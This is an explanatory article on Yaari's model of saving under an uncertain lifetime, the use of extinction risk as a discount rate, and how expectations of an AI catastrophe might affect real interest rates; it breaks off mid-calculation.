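# Yaari's uncertain-lifetime model and discounting for existential risk

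## Yaari's model of saving when the length of life is uncertain

Yaari's uncertain-lifetime model is a theory of how a person who does not know when she will die should spread her spending over the years. It is the usual source for the idea that a risk of death works like an extra discount rate. The Israeli economist Menahem Yaari developed the model as a doctoral student at Stanford University and published it in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965).

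Leung (2000), in *Why Do Some Households Save So Little?*, finds the basic idea in John Rae in 1834 and Irving Fisher in 1930, and Yaari credited Fisher with it. But the standard models of saving in the 1950s assumed that people knew when they would die, and nobody had worked out what a rational person does without knowing that. Yaari wanted to explain behaviour, in particular why people around retirement run down their savings so slowly. He did not set out to write investment advice, according to *My Lunch with Professor Menahem Yaari*, an account of a much later conversation with him.

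### From an uncertain date of death to a discount rate

Suppose a saver has 100 units of wealth, no wages and nobody to leave money to. Her savings earn a real interest rate r, which is the rate after expected inflation. At r = 3%, giving up 100 units of consumption now lets her consume 103 units next year.

Her utility function u(c) gives her level of welfare at each rate of consumption c. The more she consumes, the less an extra unit is worth to her, and the curvature γ measures how fast its value falls. With constant curvature, the value of an extra unit is c^(−γ), so at γ = 2 doubling her consumption cuts that value to a quarter. She may also have a pure time preference ρ, the rate at which she discounts later welfare only because it is later. Here, ρ is 1% a year.

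The hazard rate μ is the consumer's chance of dying per unit of time, given that she is still alive. Over a short interval dt, a fraction μ·dt of the people still alive die, so the probability S(t) of being alive at time t shrinks at the rate μ. If μ is constant, S(t) = e^(−μt). At a constant hazard of 2% a year, she lives another 50 years on average and has a roughly even chance of living at least 35.

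Suppose she dies at time T. Her lifetime utility is then the sum of discounted utility up to that date:

∫ from 0 to T of e^(−ρt) u(c(t)) dt

She does not know T, so she maximises the average of this over all the dates on which she might die. The trick is to let the integral run to infinity and multiply the utility at each moment by a switch that equals 1 while she lives and 0 afterwards. The average value of the switch at time t is just the probability that she is alive then. So expected utility is

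∫ from 0 to ∞ of e^(−ρt) S(t) u(c(t)) dt

and with a constant hazard the two weights merge into one, e^(−(ρ+μ)t). The effective discount rate is ρ + μ, here 3% instead of 1%.

She gives spending at 80 less weight than ρ alone would imply because she may not be alive to enjoy it, not because she cares less about her later self. Her best spending plan also doesn't depend on how bad she thinks death is. Adding a constant to u makes every year of life more valuable to her, but it doesn't change the plan, because in this model her spending has no effect on when she dies.

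Yaari's model allows any pattern of mortality, so the effective discount rate at time t is generally ρ + μ(t), where μ(t) is the hazard at that time. For real people, this rate rises steeply with age. *Yaari's LifeCycle Model in the 21st Century* (Milevsky, Huang and Salisbury, 2011) uses a mortality curve in which the hazard is 0.8% a year at 65, 2.3% at 75, 6.7% at 85 and 19% at 95. Yaari assumed that the saver knows the whole survival curve from the start. Milevsky, Huang and Salisbury relax this assumption by letting the hazard vary randomly over time.

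The French economist Olivier Blanchard made the constant hazard standard with his 1985 model of "perpetual youth", which placed Yaari's savers in a model of a whole economy. In Blanchard's model, a thousand-year-old and a newborn have the same chance of dying within the year (Johns Hopkins University, *The Blanchard (1985) Model of Perpetual Youth*). He assumed this so that people of every age would spend the same fraction of their wealth, which let him add up their decisions exactly. The assumption makes the model less realistic. In *A life-cycle overlapping-generations model of the small open economy*, Heijdra and Romp (2008) found that a hazard that is nearly flat in youth and rises exponentially in old age fitted Dutch data far better than a constant one. Blanchard thought that a constant hazard might suit a family dynasty better than a person, where "death" would mean that the line dies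 out or that parents stop leaving money to their children.

### Four cases

Yaari solved the problem for four cases, which differ in whether the saver cares about leaving money behind and whether she can buy insurance through what he called actuarial notes. A saver who buys a note holds an annuity, which pays her more than the market interest rate while she lives and nothing after she dies. A saver who sells a note is in effect buying life insurance.

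| | No insurance | Actuarially fair insurance |
|---|---|---|
| No bequest motive | Case A: consumption grows at (r − ρ − μ)/γ | Case C: all savings go into annuities, and consumption grows at (r − ρ)/γ |
| Bequest motive | Case B: one stock of wealth has to serve both the saver and her heirs | Case D: annuities pay for the saver's own consumption, ordinary bonds go to the heirs |

These growth rates hold when the utility function has constant curvature. People usually cite Yaari for the formula in Case A, which adds the hazard rate to the rate of time preference.

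### Case A: the saver without annuities

To find her best plan, ask when she can no longer gain by moving a little consumption from one date to another. This condition is the Euler equation. If she saves one unit at time t, she loses u′(c(t)), the value of an extra unit at that date. A moment dt later she has 1 + r·dt units to spend, but she gives whatever they bring her a weight of only 1 − (ρ + μ)dt, for impatience and for the chance that she has died. Setting loss equal to gain, the value of an extra unit must fall over time at the rate r − ρ − μ. Since that value is c^(−γ), it falls γ times as fast as consumption grows, and consumption therefore grows at

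g = (r − ρ − μ)/γ

Leung derives the same condition for a general utility function. (Read across a whole economy, with the interest rate as the unknown, it becomes the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + γg, which gains a term δ when there is a hazard of human extinction.)

With r = 3%, ρ = 1%, μ = 2% and γ = 2, consumption growth is zero. The saver lives on her interest of 3 units a year and dies with her 100 units unspent. This is wasteful, since she has no use for an estate, but spending more today would risk leaving her poor if she lived to 95.

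Milevsky and colleagues find the same pattern with realistic mortality. A 65-year-old with 100 units, a real return of 2.5% and a curvature of 4 starts by spending 4.61 a year. Her spending falls to 4.44 at 75, 4.01 at 85 and 2.98 at 95. Her time preference equals the interest rate, so she would keep her spending flat if she faced no risk of death, and the whole decline comes from that risk.

Yaari also had to require that the saver never be in debt, because she might die before repaying. A model with a fixed date of death does not need this constraint. Leung shows that it matters more than it seems to, because the hazard of death, and with it the effective discount rate, goes to infinity near the maximum possible age. Anyone with a pension or other income at that age will therefore spend all her wealth before reaching it, then live on that income alone. In some of his simulations, the wealth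 runs out only a few years after retirement.

Whether an uncertain lifetime makes people save less depends partly on the comparison. The term μ raises the discount rate relative to a saver who never dies. The comparison is less simple with someone who knows that she has exactly 50 years left, which is our saver's average. At γ = 2, the person who knows her date of death starts by spending 3.16 a year, more than our saver's 3.00, because she need not keep anything back for a very long life. At γ = 1, she starts by spending only 2.54, while our saver still spends 3.00. Uncertainty gives people a reason to spend sooner, since they may die early, and a reason to hold back, since they may live long. The curvature of utility determines which effect is larger. Economists have disagreed about the net effect under realistic assumptions. In widely cited calculations from 1981, James Davies found that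 uncertainty slows the rundown of wealth. Leung, who let wealth run out before the maximum age, found that uncertainty speeds it up in almost all his cases.

### Case C: why insurance makes the hazard disappear

If 10,000 such savers pool their wealth, 100 units each, and agree that anyone who dies leaves her share to the others, about 200 of them will die in a year. Their 20,000 units, divided among the survivors, give each about 2 units on top of the 3 units of interest. Each survivor therefore earns 5%, which is r + μ. An annuity is actuarially fair if the insurer breaks even, which it does by paying this rate and keeping the savings of those who die.

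Put the higher return into the Euler equation. The saver still discounts at ρ + μ, but her savings now earn r + μ, so consumption grows at

g = (r + μ − ρ − μ)/γ = (r − ρ)/γ

or 1% a year with the same numbers. She is only 98% as likely to be alive next year, and for that very reason a unit of consumption next year, payable only if she is alive, costs her about 2% less. The chance of dying lowers the value of future consumption and its price by the same proportion. (The pool needs survivors to pay, so nobody can run one against human extinction.)

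The hazard drops out of the growth rate but not out of the level of spending. With constant growth, a saver without wages can afford to start at her wealth times the difference between her return and her growth rate:

| Saver with 100 units | Return | Growth of consumption | Spending at the start | Spending in year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of death | 3% | 1% | 2.00 | 2.70 |
| 2% hazard, no annuities | 3% | 0% | 3.00 | 3.00 |
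| 2% hazard, fair annuities | 5% | 1% | 4.00 | 5.40 |

The saver with annuities consumes more at every date than the one without, and gives up only an estate she did not want to leave. Yaari therefore concluded that people without a bequest motive should put everything into annuities. Milevsky's 65-year-old would get 6.33 a year for life by doing so, compared with consumption that starts at 4.61 a year without annuities.

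Barro and Friedman (1977), in *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, give the clearest proof of the cancellation. Their consumer lives for at most a fixed number of periods and reaches period i with probability qᵢ. She has no time preference, the interest rate is zero, and she can buy fair insurance. Her expected utility is the sum of qᵢu(cᵢ), and her budget constraint requires that the sum of qᵢcᵢ equal her expected lifetime income plus her initial assets. Because qᵢ multiplies both utility in the objective and consumption in the budget, it cancels. At the optimum, an extra unit of consumption therefore adds the same utility in every period, and consumption is constant for as long as she lives. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, Arthur Pigou and Milton Friedman had argued that uncertainty about survival is a reason to discount the future. Barro and Friedman reply that this argument is invalid in a world with perfect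 insurance. A positive interest rate or some time preference would make consumption rise or fall over time, but it would have the same effect for a person who knew her date of death.

They also reach the less obvious result that people can be better off not knowing when they will die. Suppose a person has 120 units, no income, and an even chance of living 20 or 60 years. With insurance, she can consume 3 units a year for as long as she lives. If everyone instead learns her date of death at birth, before she can buy insurance, she will consume 6 units a year if her life is short and 2 if it is long. Average lifetime consumption is 120 units either way, but a person with concave utility prefers a certain 3 units a year to a gamble between 6 and 2. Once people can also invest in education, the answer becomes ambiguous, because it helps to know how many years the investment will have to earn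 a return.

### Cases B and D: the saver with heirs

If the saver wants to leave money behind but cannot insure, a single stock of wealth does two jobs. It pays for her old age if she lives and goes to her heirs if she dies, and the amount that suits one purpose need not suit the other. In Case B, accordingly, the value of an extra unit of consumption and the value of an extra unit of bequest are not necessarily equal. For a constant hazard the Euler equation gains a term. Write v′ for the value that she puts on one more unit in her estate, and consumption grows at

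g = [r − ρ − μ(1 − v′/u′)]/γ

If she doesn't care about her heirs, v′ is zero and the result is the same as in Case A. If a unit left to them is worth half as much to her as a unit consumed, only half the hazard counts as a discount rate. If the two are worth the same to her, the hazard drops out even without insurance, because from her point of view dying does not waste the money.

With insurance, the consumer can choose her consumption and her bequest separately. This lets her meet the condition Yaari derived for Case D, that at every moment the weighted value of one more unit of consumption equals the weighted value of one more unit of bequest. RiversHedge's *Some Random Notes on my Nth Read of Yaari '65* (2023), a blog post that quotes the original text, reproduces this condition. If she has 100 units and wants to leave 40, she buys annuities with 60 and keeps the rest in bonds. If she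 wants to leave more than she owns, she buys life insurance. Her own consumption grows at (r − ρ)/γ, as in Case C.

These results depend on some strong premises. *Annuities and Individual Welfare* lists those behind the advice to annuitise everything: the saver maximises expected utility, her utility is separable over time, she is unsure only of her date of death, she has no bequest motive, and the annuities are fair. Of these, Yaari's four cases vary the bequest motive and the fairness of the annuities, but all four assume separable utility.

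### Whether utility adds up over time

Separability here means that lifetime utility is a sum in which the value of a good year at 70 does not depend on how many years came before it or will come after. The economist Antoine Bommier (2006) objects in *Uncertain Lifetime and Intertemporal Choice* that this amounts to assuming people are risk-neutral about how long they live.

If a person has no time preference and a steady living standard worth one unit of utility a year, the additive model makes her indifferent between 40 more years of life for certain and a coin toss between 20 and 60. Both options are worth 40 units, since half of 20 plus half of 60 is 40. This holds whatever the value of γ, because γ describes her attitude to variation in consumption, and her consumption here is constant. Many people would presumably prefer the certain 40 years.

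A defender of the additive model can answer that time preference accounts for this. With ρ = 1%, 40 certain years are worth 33.0 and the gamble 31.6, so she does take the safe option. But ρ then represents both impatience and a dislike of dying young, and the model cannot set the two separately.

One way to drop the premise is to add up utility without time preference and pass the total through a function φ that flattens out, so that each further year adds less to the value of the life as a whole. An extra unit of utility at time t is then weighted by the survival probability, as before, times the average slope of φ at the end of her life, given that she is still alive at t. This average slope also falls with time, because surviving to a later date means a longer life, and the slope is lower at the end of a longer life. She therefore discounts the future by more than the survival probability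 alone, even though she has no impatience. Her effective discount rate is the hazard multiplied by a number greater than one, instead of the hazard plus a constant. That number is the slope of φ if she dies at t divided by the average slope if she lives on.

If a person's risk aversion over length of life is constant at 1%, the hazard is 2% and their living standard is steady, that multiplier is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3%. Yaari's formula gives the same 3% with ρ = 1%. This match illustrates a more general result in *Uncertain Lifetime and Intertemporal Choice*. Constant risk aversion over length of life leads, to a first approximation, to exponential discounting, in which the discount rate is the same at every horizon. Hyperbolic risk aversion leads to hyperbolic discounting, in which the rate falls as the horizon lengthens. An earlier paper, Bommier's *Aversion for early death and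 the structure of time preference* (2001), reports that simulations with realistic mortality strongly favour the hyperbolic form. A person who discounts in this way may make a plan and later want to abandon it, even without new information.

The change also undoes part of the result for insured savers. Fair annuities cancel the effect of the survival probability, but not that of the slope of φ. In Barro and Friedman's model, with a zero interest rate and perfect insurance, such a person's consumption would decline as she ages, so the uncertainty of life gives her a reason to favour the present even when she is fully insured.

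The dispute is hard to settle because both models can fit the same behaviour. Bommier (2007) shows that a model with risk aversion and no time preference can reproduce every prediction of the additive one, so long as mortality stays the same. Their predictions differ when mortality changes. If the saver learns that she will live exactly 50 more years, she still discounts at 1% in the additive model, but in the alternative her discount rate drops to zero, since all of it came from not knowing when she would die. Researchers therefore cannot tell which model is right from records of how people save under a single life table, and anyone predicting the response to a new risk of death has to choose between them on other grounds.

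## When the risk of human extinction justifies discounting the future

Suppose a government is choosing between a project that helps people now and one that helps people a century from now. It cares equally about everyone, whenever they live, so its pure time preference ρ is zero. (Economists call this idealised decision-maker a social planner.) The planner should still discount, because there may be nobody left to help. If the hazard of human extinction is a constant δ, people will exist at time t with probability e^(−δt), and expected welfare is

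∫ from 0 to ∞ of e^(−δt) W(t) dt

where W(t) is total welfare at time t if anyone is alive. This is Yaari's calculation, with the end of humanity in place of the saver's death.

The best-known use of the argument is in the Stern Review, Nicholas Stern's 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change. Stern rejected pure time preference on ethical grounds, since a person's date of birth is no reason to count her welfare for less. He accepted only one reason for discounting welfare itself, which was that a shock from outside the analysis, such as a meteorite, might kill everyone. He set δ at 0.1% a year, which implies a chance of almost 10% that humanity dies out within a century. Stern conceded that this seems high, and that humanity's survival so far would be remarkable if the hazard had always been so large.

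At an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, a species has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years, and ours has lasted roughly 300,000. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the natural hazard is below 1 in 870,000 a year, based on the record of natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammals. So Stern's figure is plausible only as a guess about recent, man-made dangers. Even then, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks it is at least ten times too high, while the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

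Discounting at δ accounts for the chance that later people will never exist, so evidence about asteroids or weapons can change it. Such evidence has no bearing on ρ, the rate of pure time preference, which gives later people less weight even if they are certain to exist. William Nordhaus, Stern's best-known critic on this point, used a ρ of 1.5% a year in his climate model. At that rate, a person living in 100 years counts for 22% as much as someone alive now. Stern's planner gives her a weight of 90%, and would give her full weight if her existence were certain.

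The argument also requires extinction, not just a disaster. If a war kills most people, the survivors still need help, probably more than before. Ord's one-in-six estimate includes catastrophes that permanently ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone, so it can't simply be converted into δ.

The discount rate for money also depends on consumption growth. With ρ = 0, δ = 0.1%, γ = 1 and growth of 1.3% a year, the Ramsey rule gives Stern's rate of 1.4% a year, nearly all of it because future people will be richer.

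### Why extinction differs from one person's death

Fair annuities offset the effect of a saver's own mortality risk μ on her consumption growth, but they can't offset the extinction hazard δ because no survivors would be left to receive payments. δ therefore stays in her discount rate, and her consumption grows at (r − ρ − δ)/γ.

For anyone who cares about a group, births work much like insurance. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate how much of each risk remains once births replace deaths. They start from Blanchard's constant-hazard model and remove every other reason to discount. In each period, a person dies with probability μ, everyone dies with probability δ, and the birth rate is b. The discount factor is the weight on welfare one period later. The last column below gives an example with μ = 2%, δ = 0.1% and a constant population.

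| Whose welfare counts | Discount factor | With a constant population | Discount rate in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A selfish individual | (1 − δ)(1 − μ) | (1 − δ)(1 − μ) | 2.1% |
| A dynasty, all members counted | (1 − δ)(1 − μ)(1 + b) | 1 − δ | 0.1% |
| A dynasty, with size given partial weight θ | (1 − δ)[(1 − μ)(1 + b)]^θ | 1 − δ | 0.1% |
| A "selfish gene" | (1 − δ)(1 − μ)(1 + b)^α | (1 − δ)(1 − μ)^(1−α) | 1.1% if α = ½ |
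| A social planner, in the long run | (1 − δ)(1 − μ)(1 + b) | 1 − δ | 0.1% |

A selfish individual discounts the future for any risk of her own death, whether she would die alone or with everyone else. The head of a dynasty values a descendant's consumption as much as her own, so if a birth makes up for every death, she discounts only for the risk of extinction. For a gene, a birth doesn't fully make up for a death, because a death destroys a whole genome and a birth copies only about half of one, so the discount rate still includes some individual mortality risk.

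This protection depends on strong altruism, since it is complete only for someone to whom a descendant's consumption is a full substitute for her own. Population growth can also make the sum of future welfare infinite. If the population grows by 1% a year and δ is 0.1%, a planner who adds up everyone's welfare gives next year more weight than this year. Growiec and Prettner therefore have to assume that δ exceeds the population growth rate, though they expect other reasons for discounting to solve this problem in practice.

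They also find that an extinction date everyone knows in advance adds nothing to the discount rate, however near it is, because welfare before that date keeps its full weight and there is none after it. The discount comes from not knowing when extinction will happen.

### Uncertain and falling hazards

Nobody knows δ, and using its average as the discount rate is a mistake. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1% a year. The chance of surviving to time t is then

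½e^(−0.001t) + ½e^(−0.01t)

which is 64% after 100 years and 18% after 1,000. A constant rate of 0.45% would give the same survival over 100 years, and a constant rate of 0.17% the same over 1,000. Both are below the average hazard of 0.55%, and the effective rate keeps falling towards 0.1%. The reason is that survival is itself evidence. If humanity is still here in 100 years, the odds that it lives in the safer world will have risen from 50% to 71%.

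Martin Weitzman made the general point about uncertain discount rates in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998). In the same year, Peter Sozou showed that an unknown constant hazard can produce hyperbolic discounting. If hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average probability of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt). Economists have argued over whether Weitzman's averaging is right for interest rates. Averaging is less disputable for survival probabilities, because the overall probability of survival is the average of the probabilities under each possible hazard, weighted by how likely that hazard is.

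The hazard may also change over time, and this can matter far more. At a constant 1% a year, the expected future is worth 100 years of present welfare. If the hazard is 1% for a century and 0.01% after that, it is worth

100(1 − e^(−1)) + 10,000e^(−1) ≈ 3,740 years

of which all but 63 come after the first century.

Ord relies on both points in an appendix to *The Precipice* (2020). He sets pure time preference at zero and discounts only for the risk of catastrophe. He leaves out the growth term γg because it reflects that extra money matters less to richer people, which doesn't apply to survival. Since the risk is uncertain and may fall, he concludes that we should discount the distant future roughly as if we lived in the safest world we find plausible. *The discount rate is not zero*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people who accept a discount for extinction rarely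 apply it when they describe how vast the future could be.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes that objection in *High risk, low reward*. If every century has the same value and the risk of extinction is a constant 20% a century, the expected future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand. So people who think the risk is higher should, other things equal, expect less value from the future. They can avoid this conclusion by holding that we live in a "time of perils" that will soon end, but Thorstad doubts it. If new technology has made the risk high, later technology might be expected to raise it further, and he thinks those who hope humanity will grow wiser offer few details.

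*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that Thorstad's conclusion requires near-certainty that the risk will never fall close to zero, so it is not enough for a time of perils to be unlikely. If the falling path above has a probability of 10% and the constant 1% hazard has a probability of 90%, the expected future is worth about 464 years instead of 100. The arithmetic seems right to me, but the value of the future then depends on a small probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

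Some risks don't build up with time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes the risk of each month spent with a technology from the risk of each step towards a stronger one. If a step carries a one-off 10% risk of extinction, everything after it loses 10% of its weight, whether it happens one year later or a thousand, so an annual discount rate is the wrong way to describe this risk.

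### When the choice changes the hazard

The saver in Yaari's model can't affect when she dies, and Stern meant δ to cover only shocks that climate policy can't affect. Treating the risk as independent of the decision is reasonable for a pension or a sea wall, but not for a project meant to prevent extinction.

Growiec and Prettner nevertheless draw a conclusion about prevention, which they call the paradox of doom. When people come to believe that extinction is more likely, they become more impatient and invest less in the future, including in preventing extinction, so the risk rises further. Growiec and Prettner grant one exception, which is that people who believe a particular intervention will lower the risk can approve it and lower their estimate of δ at the same time.

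The exception removes most of the paradox, since people usually propose such an intervention because they believe it will lower the risk. Their model also doesn't include spending on prevention. It shows how δ affects the weight on later consumption, and the extension to prevention is informal. The argument is strongest when prevention takes a long time to work. A safety measure that starts to help in 50 years gets a weight of 95% if δ is 0.1% a year until then, but 61% if δ is 1%.

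To see what a cut in δ is worth, let welfare be a constant v a year, with no time preference. The whole future is then worth v/δ. Removing a fraction f of this year's risk adds fδ to the chance of getting that future, and fδ × v/δ = fv. The hazard cancels. If the cut is permanent, the hazard becomes (1 − f)δ and the gain is

v/[(1 − f)δ] − v/δ = [f/(1 − f)] × v/δ

Thorstad derives the same results by the century. In years of present welfare, they come to:

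| Cut in the hazard | Value | If δ = 0.1% | If δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of one year's risk | fv | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 percentage points of one year's risk | 0.0001v/δ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| A tenth of the risk in every year | [f/(1 − f)]v/δ | 111 | 11 |

A permanent cut in risk is worth less when the risk is high, but so is any other lasting benefit, by the same proportion. For example, a project that raises welfare by a tenth forever is worth 100 years at the lower hazard and 10 at the higher one. Higher risk is therefore no reason to prefer that project to a permanent cut in risk. It does make a cut in this year's risk more attractive relative to both, because the value of that cut doesn't fall.

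With some pure time preference ρ, the case for acting now gets stronger as the annual extinction risk δ rises. Removing a fraction f of this year's risk is then worth fvδ/(ρ + δ). At ρ = 1%, this is more than five times as much when δ is 1% as when it is 0.1%. Risk that nobody can reduce weakens the incentive to act, because it has the same effect as a higher ρ.

These values assume that the remaining hazard is constant. Removing all risk for the next 100 years is worth 100 years of welfare if the hazard is otherwise always 1% a year, but about 6,360 years if the hazard would fall to 0.01% a year after that century. The value is large only if the dangerous period is short. Thorstad considers an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, when the risk is 20% a century and later drops to 0.1%. The action is worth 16 centuries of welfare if the danger lasts for two centuries, but only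 0.4 if it lasts for twenty.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason the hazard might fall. In their model, technology raises both output and danger, and a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. In their simulation, the hazard is proportional to the level of technology times the square of the share of output consumed. If consumption stays fixed, better technology makes the world safer, because all the extra output can go to safety.

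The planner weighs the value of a little more consumption now against the increase in the extinction hazard it causes, multiplied by the value of civilisation. A poor society consumes as much as it can, and the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they start to give up some consumption for safety and the hazard eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the pattern that some economists expect for pollution.

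Whether humanity can survive indefinitely depends on γ, the curvature of utility. If γ is above 1, the hazard falls fast enough for the total risk over all time to be finite. If γ is 1 or less, catastrophe is eventually certain, even under the best policy. The simulation uses γ = 1.5, a discount rate of 2%, growth of 2% and Stern's hazard of 0.1% for today. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. Greater patience raises safety spending in this model, as Growiec and Prettner would expect, but so does greater wealth.

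Thorstad's criticisms concern the 2020 version of Aschenbrenner's model, in which consumption drove the risk. He argued that technology is the main source of danger, and that even safety technology can be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids could also aim one at the Earth. The 2024 model makes the hazard depend directly on technology, but it still assumes a planner who chooses well for everyone. Actual countries bear only part of the loss from extinction, and each would prefer that others pay to prevent it, so the curve describes what a good policy would achieve and is not a forecast.

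In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) answers the separate question of how much prevention is worth to people already alive, without counting future generations. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

In Jones's model, people spend on safety for a period, usually ten years, and then face a single risk of extinction. At the optimum,

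s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where s is the share of GDP spent on safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

In his baseline, the optimal share is much larger, at 15.8% of GDP a year. The baseline assumes a 1% risk, half of which spending could eliminate, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that reducible part. The optimal share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5% and rises to 23.2% if it is 2%. Optimal spending therefore rises with the risk, which is the opposite of the paradox of doom, and this holds for people who care only about themselves. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the baseline share to 29.5%.

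Jones also ran 10 million simulations with a range of assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In 33%, the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. For example, optimal spending is zero if the risk is 0.1% and all other assumptions stay at the baseline.

The value of life matters here because spending affects survival, which it did not for Yaari's saver. Jones's $10 million value of life comes from policy on much smaller risks and may not apply to extinction, but halving it still gives an optimal spending share of 8.3%.

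The effectiveness of safety spending is harder to estimate because nobody has measured it. Gan studies a regulator who must set rules for an AI developer before knowing how productive safety research is. In a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, development at full speed carries a 75% risk that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. Doing safety research first and resuming development later cuts this risk to 8%, but gives up 13% of the value of five years of AI services. This result holds only if safety research is at least about 70% as productive as the scenario assumes.

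## How the expectation of an AI catastrophe affects interest rates

A saver who fears extinction wants to spend sooner. She can sell her bonds to someone who doesn't share her fear, but if most savers share it, there are too few buyers at the old price, so bond prices fall and interest rates rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum and developed it that November in a draft paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They released a revised version in June 2026.

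"Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates" examines whether investors expect transformative AI, defined as either AI that makes the world economy grow by at least 30% a year or AI that kills everyone. The paper argues that both prospects should raise real interest rates, so low rates suggest that investors expect neither.

### The argument

The extinction half of the argument has four steps:

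1. Investors think humanity may die out before their bonds mature.
2. Money is worthless to them after extinction.
3. They therefore want to save less or borrow more.
4. The real interest rate must rise until they are willing to hold the existing bonds.

In Yaari's model, a saver takes the interest rate as given and chooses how fast her consumption grows. For a whole economy, the simplest assumption is that people consume what the economy produces, so the growth rate of consumption is given and the interest rate has to adjust.

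The Euler equation is the same as for Yaari's saver without annuities, with δ in place of μ. For a one-year bond, with consumption of c₀ now and c₁ next year, a factor β = e^(−ρ) for impatience and a probability 1 − δ that humanity survives the year, it reads

u′(c₀) = β(1 − δ)(1 + r)u′(c₁)

The 2023 draft uses δ for both the probability of death and the probability of survival. Writing survival as 1 − δ, as Andrews and Farboodi (2026) do in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, avoids the confusion. With constant curvature and consumption growth of g, u′(c₁)/u′(c₀) is (1 + g)^(−γ). Taking logarithms, and treating the rates as small, gives

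r = ρ + δ + γg

An extinction hazard of 1% a year raises the interest rate by one percentage point, whatever the value of γ, and annuities can't offset this effect.

Growth can have a much larger effect. With ρ = 1% and γ = 1, growth of 1% a year implies an interest rate of 2%. In the draft's example of an AI boom, growth rises to 30% and the interest rate to 31%.

The effect of expected extinction on r is nevertheless more robust than the effect of faster growth. Faster growth raises r only if it makes extra money less valuable, which it might not do. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues acknowledge two exceptions. New products could keep extra money as useful as before, or people might care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's. In either case, growth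 that made everyone richer would leave r unchanged, but expected extinction would still raise it.

Uncertainty about growth, by contrast, lowers the interest rate r. If growth is lognormally distributed, r falls by γ²/2 times the variance. At γ = 2, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in annual growth would lower r by 2 points. The prospect of either a boom or a bust could therefore leave interest rates unchanged.

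### From a probability of doom to a bond yield

People usually state their fears about AI as the chance of a catastrophe by some date, and bonds have a date too. Take a bond that pays one unit in h years, and let p be the chance that humanity dies out before then. Investors value the payment at only 1 − p of what they would otherwise pay. Spread over h years, this adds

−ln(1 − p)/h

to the yield, so long as they expect the same as before if humanity survives.

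| Chance of extinction | Within | Added to the yield, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 years | 0.35 |
| 20% | 20 years | 1.1 |
| 50% | 30 years | 2.3 |
| 50% | 10 years | 6.9 |

A substantial risk can therefore imply a modest rise in interest rates. A one-in-ten chance that everyone dies within 30 years adds about a third of a percentage point. If γ is 2, investors could cancel that rise by lowering their forecast of annual growth by less than 0.2 points. Only a large risk in the near future should be easy to see in interest rates.

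The effect on yields also depends on when the risk occurs. If the 20% risk falls entirely within the next 20 years, it adds 1.1 percentage points to the 20-year yield but 0.7 to the 30-year yield. If it falls entirely in year 15, it adds nothing to the yield on a 10-year bond.

The forum post models extinction and growth together. In the baseline, the chance that transformative AI arrives starts at 2% a year and rises to 4% by the late 2030s. When it arrives, there is a 15% chance that everyone dies and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30%. The 30-year real interest rate is 5.9%, compared with 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI. With a 50% chance of arrival within ten years, and the same yearly chance after that, the rate would be 6.5 points higher than with no such prospect.

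Most of the baseline rise comes from the possibility of explosive growth, and very little from the risk of extinction. The yearly figures imply roughly a 63% chance that transformative AI arrives within 30 years, and hence about a 9.5% chance of extinction. By the formula above, that risk alone would add a third of a percentage point to interest rates.

Raising the chance that the AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% moves the modelled rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The change is small because a bond payment after 15 years of 30% growth is worth almost as little to today's buyer as a payment after extinction. People would by then consume about 51 times as much as before, and with γ = 1 an extra unit of consumption would be worth about a fiftieth of what it was. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, a world of unlimited plenty has exactly the same effect on bond prices as extinction. A high interest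 rate could therefore show that investors expected an enormous change without showing whether they expected it to be good or bad.

### Disasters that leave survivors

The second step of the argument fails if people survive the catastrophe. Someone who has lost half her income needs money badly, so a bond that still paid would be valuable to her. People who expect such a disaster therefore save more, which pushes the interest rate down.

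Economists knew about this effect long before anyone applied it to AI. Thomas Rietz (1988) and Robert Barro (2006) used rare disasters to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds. In a depression or war, shares collapse while the safest bonds keep paying, so investors accept a low return on the bonds. Chow and colleagues agree that such a disaster may lower real rates, and their claim covers only extinction.

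The difference is large. Let γ be 2, and suppose there is a 1% chance each year that consumption halves. After the disaster, an extra unit is worth 2² = 4 times as much as before. Leaving ordinary growth aside, the average value of a unit next year is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 4 = 1.03

times its value today, and r falls by about 3 points. If the 1% is instead a chance of extinction, the average is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

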